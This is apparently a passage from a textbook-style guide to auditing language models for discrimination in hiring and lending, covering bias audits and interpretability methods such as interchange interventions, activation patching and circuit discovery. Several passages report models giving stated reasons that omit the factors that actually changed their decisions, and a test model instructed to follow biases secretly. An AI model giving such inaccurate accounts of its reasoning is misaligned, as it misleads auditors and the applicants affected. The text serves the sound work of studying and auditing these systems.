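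The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering removed these gaps, but instructing them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought a gap back. (The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they deleted it.

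A larger audit of newer models found much less disparity between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the name. The models rated candidates, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, on a base rate of 56%.

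The order of the list affected rankings at least as much as race did. A candidate listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the data were too noisy to establish that the order effect was larger. An employer that always lists candidates alphabetically would give some of them this small advantage every time.

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked what their test could detect by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. A side test with reworded instructions nearly misled them. Black-named candidates seemed to do worse by 0.32, but the applications carrying those names in that subset were weaker to begin with. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

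The two audits don't necessarily conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, much like the setting in which the 2025 models also showed little bias. This result is encouraging for the newer models, but it doesn't show that they would stay even-handed with a company's own text around the résumé. An auditor of a particular employer can avoid this uncertainty by testing with the prompt template that the employer sealed.

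### From outcomes to mechanisms

A model that gives like cases like outcomes may still process them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, submitted 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was typical of White or Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The decision differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other, a split consistent with chance (p = 0.83).

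Inside the network, however, the average difference in activations between the two groups grew from layer to layer but almost disappeared in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied this difference by as much as 40 and added it to the activations in the middle layers. This turned almost all of the 32 approved applications with White-associated names into refusals. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction for refused applications with Black-associated names changed few decisions.

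The network therefore carried information related to the names that could affect a decision. But the experiment used forty times the difference that a real name usually produces, so it does not show that the model decided the two groups' applications by different steps. The model may have used the same steps for both, and the extra information may have had no effect. The matching approval rates are compatible with either possibility.

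Unequal outcomes don't prove that a network used different processes, either. At branch 3, the lending network refuses an applicant whose income exceeds debt by 0.99 and approves one whose income exceeds it by 1.01, but it performs the same subtraction for both. Language models also tend to change their answers on close calls. In the tests for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, about 3% of Jev's verdicts on one set of items changed at least once over five runs. For each of these, the average probability of a favourable verdict was between 0.4 and 0.6. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cases whose verdicts varied most on repeated runs were also the most likely to flip when researchers altered the text.

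A network can discriminate even if it decides every case by the same process. Suppose it scored every applicant as income minus debt, minus one point for a particular surname. Two applicants with the same income and debt would get different scores if only one of them had that surname.

A large change in score can suggest a second mechanism. Moving an applicant to branch 10 adds ten points to the lending network's score, and an auditor should find a decision flipped by that jump more suspicious than one flipped by a slight shift near the cut-off. The jump doesn't prove there is a second mechanism, because one formula can give a single input a very large weight.

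### The model's own reasons

A language model can also write out reasons for a decision, either before it answers or when asked afterwards. If these reasons were reliable, they would be the simplest evidence of how it decides.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found several parallel paths. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

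That is a correct way to add, so the explanation alone could not have revealed the mismatch. The researchers suggested that the model learned to add through one process and learned to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. They also had evidence that the model used the table entry. In another task that depended on the same sum, they replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and the last digit changed from 5 to 8, as it should. The example is limited evidence about decisions, because it concerns one kind of sum and the model gave its explanation only after answering.

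Reasons that a model writes before it answers are more likely to be part of the process than reasons it writes afterward, because they are part of the input it uses to produce the decision. But they can omit the factor that changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed only the signal of race or gender, and its written reasoning never acknowledged either one. They suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on problems too hard to solve without it. Résumé screening is not such a problem, because a model can easily find a plausible justification for either answer.

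In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked systematically for factors that changed models' decisions but went unmentioned. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. One language model proposed factors that might influence the decisions, and others edited each application to strengthen or remove a factor. The researchers then used McNemar's test to check whether the decisions shifted. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

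Unmentioned factors influenced the decisions of every model tested. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Both Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, showed the same number of unmentioned biases as a related model without that training.

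Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method on a model they had instructed to follow particular biases secretly, and the method detected 85% of them. However, the edits may have changed more than the intended factor, and the program that looked for mentions agreed with human readers only 84% of the time.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. On loan applications, it often noted such details and called them irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted those remarks as mentions too, so a high rate of mentions shows that the model wrote about a factor but not that it described the factor's effect correctly.

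An auditor should therefore take it seriously when a forbidden factor appears among a model's stated reasons, but shouldn't clear a model because none appears. The European Court of Justice requires a lender to describe the procedure "actually applied", and a lender that copied the model's stated reasons into its refusal letters could not assume it had done so. The reasons can still be tested as predictions. If a letter gives an applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, the auditor can lower the debts and resubmit the application. If the model still refuses it however small the debts become, the letter omitted at least one other reason for the refusal.

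## Stating a mechanism as a hypothesis and testing it inside the network

An auditor who has the weights can test a claim about mechanism much as they would test the reasons in a refusal letter, except that they change a value inside the network partway through a decision. The claim must be precise enough for the auditor to predict the network's output after the change.

### Swapping a value inside the network

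*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a short algorithm counts as an accurate simplification of a more complicated system. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a procedure for neural networks. The researcher proposes a high-level model, says which activations carry each of its variables, and changes those activations to see whether the network responds as the high-level model does.

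Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. One possible high-level model computes P = X + Y first and then adds Z. Suppose a researcher thinks that a particular group of activations in the middle of the network carries P. An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the test has three steps:

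1. Run the network on the source and record the chosen activations. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones when the calculation reaches them.
3. Let the network finish, and read its answer.

Without the swap, the answer would be 6. With it, P is 9 and Z is still 3, so a network that uses P must answer 9 + 3 = 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the swapped activations had no effect on this sum, and an answer of 15 would suggest that they carried the source's whole total.

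An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis only weakly, because other hypotheses predict it too. If the activations carried Y + Z, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the base's X would again give 12. Activations carrying X + Z would also give 12. A better test uses (2, 2, 5) as the base and (1, 7, 9) as the source. The answer should then be 13 if the activations carry X + Y, 18 if they carry Y + Z, and 12 if they carry X + Z.

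The hypothesis is fully confirmed only if the prediction holds for every pair of base and source inputs. Geiger and colleagues let each number run from 0 to 9, which gives 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. There are too many possible pairs of loan applications to test them all, so an auditor has to test a sample.

Researchers can check whether activations contain the variable by training a *probe*, a small model that reads a variable from another network's activations. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use, as may have happened with the names in the mortgage experiment. Swapping shows whether the information affects the output. When Geiger and colleagues tried probes on a language model, the probes could read the variable in nearly every place tested, but swaps had the predicted effect in only a few.

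Copying h1 and h2 together from one applicant to another in the three-unit lending network was an interchange intervention too.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The table shows six invented swaps for a network that adds three numbers.

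| Base | Source | P from the source | Predicted answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 12 | 12 | yes |
| (2, 2, 5) | (1, 7, 9) | 8 | 13 | 13 | yes |
| (6, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 9) | 6 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| (5, 4, 1) | (2, 8, 3) | 10 | 11 | 11 | yes |
| (3, 6, 4) | (8, 1, 2) | 9 | 13 | 13 | yes |
| (7, 2, 6) | (1, 3, 5) | 4 | 10 | 9 | no |

Five of the six swaps match, so the accuracy is 5/6, or about 83%. The fifth swap is weak evidence, though, because P is 9 for both the base and the source. The right answer is 13 with or without the swap, so a network that did not use those activations would also pass. Geiger and colleagues counted a result as a success only if it included at least one swap that should change the output. Without the fifth swap, the accuracy is 4/5, or 80%.

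The failure in the last row gave 9, which is what we would get if the activations had carried only X, since 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. One such result could be an accident, but if it happened for a whole class of inputs, the network might be adding in a different order for those inputs.

The score depends on which swaps the researcher runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the score relative to a probability distribution over swaps, and notes that it equals the network's ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input. An auditor who receives a score of 95% should therefore ask how the researcher chose the pairs of inputs and how many of the swaps should have changed the output.

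In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained to judge how one sentence bears on another, such as whether the first implies the second. BERT was right on 88% of new examples. The researchers took 1,000 examples that it had judged correctly and swapped activations between every pair. Their high-level model, which compares matching phrases in the two sentences, fitted only partly. They therefore looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer, and stated that their explanation was valid only for such a group. Pîslar and colleagues later called this standard too rigid because a single failed swap counts as total failure, but it produces a claim with a stated range, which an auditor needs.

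### Finding the activations that carry a variable

So far the researcher has had to guess where the network keeps P. Trying one group of units after another is slow, and it can fail even when the hypothesis is right, because a network may spread a value over several units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to calculate by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 are each 1 (true) or 0 (false), and it should output "true" only when both are 1. The hidden units, with rounded weights, are

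h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

and the output is "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8.

The network is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose h1 carries the first input and h2 the second. We test this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's h1 with the source's should then have the same effect as changing the base's first input to 1, so we predict "true". The source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

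The hypothesis failed because each unit mixes both inputs. We can treat h1 and h2 as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper and turn the axes by 20 degrees. The new coordinates are

y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2

y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

and, apart from rounding, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. If we now swap y1 instead of h1 and turn the axes back, h1 + h2 is 1.88 and the network outputs "true", as predicted. The network did keep the two inputs separate, but not in separate units.

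A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of units, so nobody could guess the right rotation. *Distributed alignment search* learns it. The method starts with a random rotation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between a base and a source, and compares the network's output with the high-level model's prediction. It adjusts the rotation slightly to make the two agree more often, and repeats this over many pairs. The network's weights stay frozen. In the original method, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number as well.

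Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a small network that received two pairs of objects and reported whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, the search found a rotation with 100% accuracy for this algorithm, while a search through groups of unrotated units reached at most 60%. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all the other work to the last step, also solves the task perfectly, but its accuracy as an account of the network stayed close to 50%, about chance. The method can therefore reject a hypothesis that fits every output. These accuracies come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high.

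A perfect score can also mislead about what the activations represent. In a second experiment, the high-level model had a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The search found activations in BERT that matched this variable on 100% of swaps. But the researchers could split those activations almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The activations stored the two words separately, and BERT had not yet computed how they were related.

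The method can also test the schoolbook account of addition that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, tested whether two open models use a "carry the one" variable. In one swap the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. The base needs a carry and the source doesn't, so a network that uses this variable should answer 32 instead of 42. At the best layer for each model, the swaps gave the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma-2 2B. Predictions were much more accurate for the hypothesis that a model answers easy multiple-choice science questions by first finding the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. With distributed alignment search, accuracy at the best layer was 84% to 88% for the position and 94% to 99% for the letter.

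A low score such as 44% could mean either that the network doesn't use the variable or that the search looked in the wrong place. Mueller and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation because they tried only a few positions in the text and one type of activation. They also left out every example that the network got wrong. That makes sense for studying how a network succeeds, but an auditor who did the same would exclude the mistaken decisions, which are often the ones people complain about.

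### Circuits and activation patching

To use causal abstraction, researchers need a proposed algorithm to test. When they don't have one, they often start by finding which parts of the network matter for a task. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In a language model, the components are usually *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another, and blocks of units that process each word separately.

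The standard example is *indirect object identification*. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the components responsible, a researcher also runs the model on a *counterfactual* sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". *Activation patching* replaces one component's activation on the first sentence with its activation on the second. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops sharply, the component matters. If the preference stays the same, the component is probably irrelevant to this choice, or another component can compensate for the change.

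Activation patching is the same operation as an interchange intervention, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search as activation patching in transformed coordinates. Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether the output changes to a predicted value, while in a circuit search they use patching to measure how much the output changes.

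Some researchers instead set a component's activation to zero or to its average, which is another form of *ablation*. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual sentences so that the component only takes values that some input would actually produce.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way to use patching to find a circuit. On each example, the researcher scores every connection (or *edge*) between components by the effect of patching it. The researcher then averages each edge's scores over the dataset, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the network's behaviour, generally at least 80%.

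Patching every edge separately takes at least one forward pass per edge, which is too slow for large models. Faster methods estimate the effects from *gradients*, which measure how much a tiny change in each activation would change the output. Mueller and colleagues found that one such method, which averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs, performed best overall.

### The faithfulness score

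To check a circuit, a researcher leaves its edges alone and replaces the values on all the others with their values on the counterfactual input. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, usually as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer, averaged over the examples. G is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every value comes from the counterfactual input.

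Suppose the full network scores "Mary" 3 points above "John" on average, so m(G) = 3. With everything replaced, it prefers "John" by 2 points, so m(∅) = −2. If the circuit alone prefers "Mary" by 2.5 points, its faithfulness is

(2.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 5 = 0.9

A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average preference as the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. Rai and colleagues point out that the score can fall outside this range. If the circuit preferred "Mary" by 3.5 points, its faithfulness would be 1.1. This can happen when the researcher leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish finding the components that help the network succeed from explaining everything it does, and measure each separately. An auditor usually needs the full explanation, because a component that pushes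 towards the wrong answer may cause some of the wrong decisions.

Circuits with the same faithfulness of 0.9 can behave very differently on individual examples. One circuit may prefer "Mary" by 2.5 points on each of 100 sentences. Another may match the full network exactly on 90 sentences, at 3 points, but explain nothing about the other 10, where it scores −2, the same as the empty circuit. Both circuits average 2.5 points, the second because (90 × 3 − 10 × 2)/100 = 2.5.

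High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that the researcher has found the right edges, either. Mueller and colleagues included a small model trained to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit, so they could compare each method's ranking of edges with that circuit. The best method had an AUC of 0.81. Patching edges one at a time had found nearly perfect circuits in GPT-2 Small, but on this model its AUC was only 0.28, worse than chance. They suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing edges one by one may not predict the effect of removing many together.

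### Two early successes

In 2022 a group that included Kevin Wang and Jacob Steinhardt published a circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. It was one of the first detailed accounts of how a real language model, rather than one built for the purpose, performs a language task. The circuit used 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others pass this information to a later group of heads, which therefore attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The circuit reproduced about 87% of the full model's average preference for the right name.

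The group also found backup heads, which took over when it ablated the heads that usually copy the name. Removing a part to measure its importance can therefore mislead, because the network may compensate and make an important part look dispensable. Later researchers used the task to try out new methods, partly because even small models do it well. Rai and colleagues cite 2026 work that found more than one mechanism for the task.

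A more complete description came in 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a very small language-model-style network trained on addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network turns each number into an angle, much as a clock does with the hours. For a number a, the angle is 2πka/113, where k is one of a few whole numbers that the network settled on during training. The network then uses the school formula

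cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and its counterpart for the sine to add the two angles. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score that depends on the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The cosine is largest when that angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

Nanda's group identified these steps in the weights and activations, and supported this finding with ablations. Removing the angles they identified ruined the network's performance, while removing the other patterns did no harm. The network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could check their account on all of them.

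Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks on modular addition and found that small changes in their design or starting weights could lead to a different algorithm. Some networks ran several algorithms at once. The clock-like description still holds for the network that Nanda's group examined, but it may not hold for another network with the same task and accuracy. An auditor therefore can't apply an explanation of one version of a lender's model to the next version without testing it again.

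### What a high score supports

A high interchange intervention accuracy or faithfulness score supports only the claim that the network behaved as the explanation predicts on average, over the inputs and swaps the researcher tested. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) takes perfect accuracy for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. A sample can't establish this, and even with a perfect match, another explanation may fit equally well.

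A high-level model of the lending network can be accurate on average and still be wrong about applicants from the one branch that matters, code 10. Suppose the model is "subtract debt from income and approve if the difference is at least 1", and one application in a thousand has code 10. If we copy h1 and h2 from one randomly chosen applicant to another, the model's prediction can fail only when the base has code 10. Its accuracy is therefore at least 99.9%, and a sample of a few hundred swaps would probably contain no failures.

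Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If a researcher compares "Mary" with a name that doesn't appear in the sentence, the circuit only has to explain why the model picks a name from the sentence, not why it picks the right one. Similarly, an auditor who swaps values only between applicants who have different incomes but the same branch would learn little about what the branch does.

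A very flexible search can produce a high score by itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested their theorem about unrestricted translations in practice by replacing the rotation in distributed alignment search with a more flexible, non-linear transformation. They used it to look for a simple algorithm for the indirect object task in a family of language models. The search reached 100% accuracy on held-out swaps, even in untrained models with random weights. With ordinary rotations, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

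*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark substantially improved their scores for locating variables by using non-linear methods. Some of these methods may have found variables that a rotation misses, but their flexibility alone could also explain part of the gain.

One safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 for the task with four objects. The search couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. If a lender's model scores 95% and a copy with random weights scores 94%, the 95% is almost no evidence of what the model learned. An auditor should also test on swaps that weren't used in the search.

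None of these precautions tests whether the network uses one mechanism for every case. According to Rai and colleagues, the standard way of finding a circuit assumes a single mechanism when it averages the edge scores. The invented scores below, for a dataset with two equally large groups of applicants, show what the average can hide.

| Edge | Score in group 1 | Score in group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
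| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three edges have the same average score, so a circuit that includes one will include the others. The network uses edge C for everybody, but A only for the first group and B only for the second. A circuit with all three could be highly faithful for both groups and give no sign that it combines two mechanisms. The researcher had a score for each case before averaging, so an auditor can ask for those scores and compare them.

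## Checking whether the mechanism changes from case to case

With a separate score for each case, an auditor can look for groups of cases before finding any circuit. Edges A and B in the table above would then stand out, because each matters to only half of the applicants. The check has four steps:

1. Score every component or connection on each case separately, by patching or by one of the faster estimates.
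2. Group the cases in which the same parts score highly.
3. Find a circuit for each group, using only that group's cases.
4. Run a *transfer test* between the groups, which measures how faithfully the circuit found on one group reproduces the network's behaviour on another.

Suppose the effects of the three edges simply add, giving 3 points of behaviour to reproduce for every applicant. The circuit for group 1, made up of A and C, reproduces all 3 points in that group, so its faithfulness there is 1. In group 2, A contributes nothing, B is missing and C supplies 1 point, so faithfulness drops to 1/3. The circuit for group 2 fails on group 1 in the same way. A circuit with all three edges scores 1 on both groups, so the difference between the groups shows up only in the transfer test.

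In the three-unit lending network, removing h3 changes nothing at codes 0 to 9 and takes away ten points at code 10. The second step would therefore separate the applicants with code 10, if the sample included any. It would also separate applicants with more income than debt from those with more debt than income, because h1 is active for one group and h2 for the other, even though the two units can count as a single rule. A separate group is a reason to suspect a separate mechanism, but the auditor still has to test whether there is one.

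### One circuit from two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues ran the usual circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using data that they expected to need two mechanisms. Half of the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half tested *entity binding*, which means keeping track of which object belongs where. A typical binding prompt describes a key in one box and a rose in another, then ends where the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. The researchers kept the 5% of edges with the highest scores.

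| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, and the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit would. Yet the circuit from the mixed data does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row would have no reason to suspect that the model handles the two kinds of prompt differently.

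The search for a mixed circuit had mostly joined the two single-task circuits together. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and when they scored edges in other ways.

### Transfer tests within one task

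We would expect a model to use different steps to add numbers than to look inside boxes. But a lender's cases are all loan applications, so the harder question is whether a model can use different mechanisms within one task.

Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: addition, entity binding, the indirect object task, and continuing a repeated sequence. Variants of a task differed in complexity (three people in the sentence instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or subject matter (single letters instead of names). For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They also applied circuits found on one variant to another, and counted the transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own by more than sampling noise could explain.

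| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from three models, and 101 of them are from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every pair of sequence variants transferred in both directions, so rewording a task does not necessarily change the mechanism.

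In the 86 one-way results, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may only overlap. In one example from Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers failed on three. We would expect this if adding three numbers takes the same steps as adding two, plus a few more. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, although circuits with different edges can sometimes compute the same thing.

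A circuit found on one kind of case can fail badly on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. The circuits changed gradually with position. Their overlap (the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges in either) was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth, so it would be hard to say at which position one mechanism stops and another starts. A lender whose prompt lists an applicant's accounts has a practical reason to run such a test, because the model may look up the eighth account differently from the first.

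Comparing lists of edges can't replace the transfer test. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. These medians are too close for overlap alone to show which circuits will transfer.

### Finding the groups without labels

Rai and colleagues knew which variant each prompt belonged to, but an auditor reviewing loan applications doesn't know in advance which ones to compare and has to find the groups from the scores.

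Their method, *data-driven circuit discovery*, adds a grouping step before the ordinary circuit search. In the version they tested, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total edge score on each example. They compress each resulting list, which can cover about a million edges, to 20 numbers. A standard clustering program then groups examples with similar numbers, and the usual search finds a circuit for each cluster.

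When GPT-2 Small was given a mixture of sequence prompts and indirect object prompts, the program made seven clusters, each containing examples from only one task. Circuits from the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequence prompts, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all of the indirect object prompts. The reverse held for circuits from the other clusters. As a control, the researchers split the same data at random. Each random group contained both tasks, and its circuit worked on both. An audit needs this control because circuits differ a little however the cases are divided.

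The results within a single task were less clear. Clustering largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the indirect object examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. The circuits for these clusters also divided clearly by variant in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random splits produced circuits that divided in two of the pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently show more structure than random splitting.

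The researchers also had to set the number of clusters themselves in these tests, because the automatic rule produced too many. An auditor wouldn't know the right number. Failing to find clusters is therefore weak evidence that the network processes every case the same way, although clusters that clearly beat a random split are good evidence that it processes some cases differently.

After finding two clusters among 500 applications, the auditor still needs a rule that assigns new applications to a cluster before saying anything about the other 50,000. Rai and colleagues leave open how to make one. If the clusters match a readable feature of the applications, such as the length of the applicant's credit history, the auditor can state the rule and check it on new cases. Otherwise the clusters describe only those 500 applications.

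### Tracing a circuit for every prompt

Another approach is to find a complete circuit for each prompt, then group the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining why each attention head attends to the word it does.

One method starts with the components that directly raise the score of the right answer. For each attention head among them, it lists everything that earlier components contributed to the activations the head compares when it attends to a word. It ranks these contributions by their effect on the head's attention and removes them one at a time, largest first, until the head would no longer attend strongly to that word. The removed contributions are the *signals* that caused the head to attend there. The method then repeats this for any attention heads that sent those signals, and continues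 back towards the input. It needs only one forward pass and no counterfactual prompt.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for the indirect object task on prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is Kelly, the second name. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", it is Justin, the first. The researchers then grouped prompts whose circuits shared signals.

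The circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two families, one for each order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits fell into a larger number of small families, which depended on the wording. An auditor therefore can't assume that the groups found in one model apply to another, even for the same task.

GPT-2 uses attention head 9.9 to copy the right name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the prompt, but the head receives different signals in each case. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling program described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, that signal can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A list of the heads involved would include 9.9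 in both cases, so it wouldn't show this difference.

They found something similar when they translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. So a bank that accepts applications in two languages could find that its model uses the same heads for both but sends them partly different signals.

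The method explains why a head attends to a word, but when a signal comes from a feed-forward block (the units that process each word separately), it does not trace what caused the block to produce that signal. The researchers traced only prompts that the model answered correctly. They used a language model to write and check descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a description that fitted better than chance. The families are based on which signals prompts share, so they are firmer evidence than the descriptions of what those signals mean.

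### How the size of the parts affects the answer

Two auditors who score the same cases could disagree about whether the mechanism is constant if they divide the network into parts of different sizes. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this on six tasks and five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as the circuit. They then calculated what share of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits.

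Median coverage was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9% when they were the single neurons inside those blocks. So across the examples of a task, the models used mostly the same large parts but mostly different neurons within them.

High coverage is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. When Li and Subramani removed each task's common set of large parts, accuracy on the task fell by only 0.7 percentage points more than when they removed another task's set. Many of these parts are apparently needed for almost anything the model does, so a model may use them on two loan applications and otherwise process the two very differently. The neurons were much more specific to a task, but too few recurred across examples to describe how a model handles the task in general.

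The scoring method matters too. Li and Subramani compared two of the faster estimates. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for large parts, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Scoring some applications with one method and the rest with the other would probably produce two groups unrelated to how the network decides. Using one method throughout avoids this, and repeating the analysis with a second method shows whether the groups depend on the method.

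### Many small rules for arithmetic

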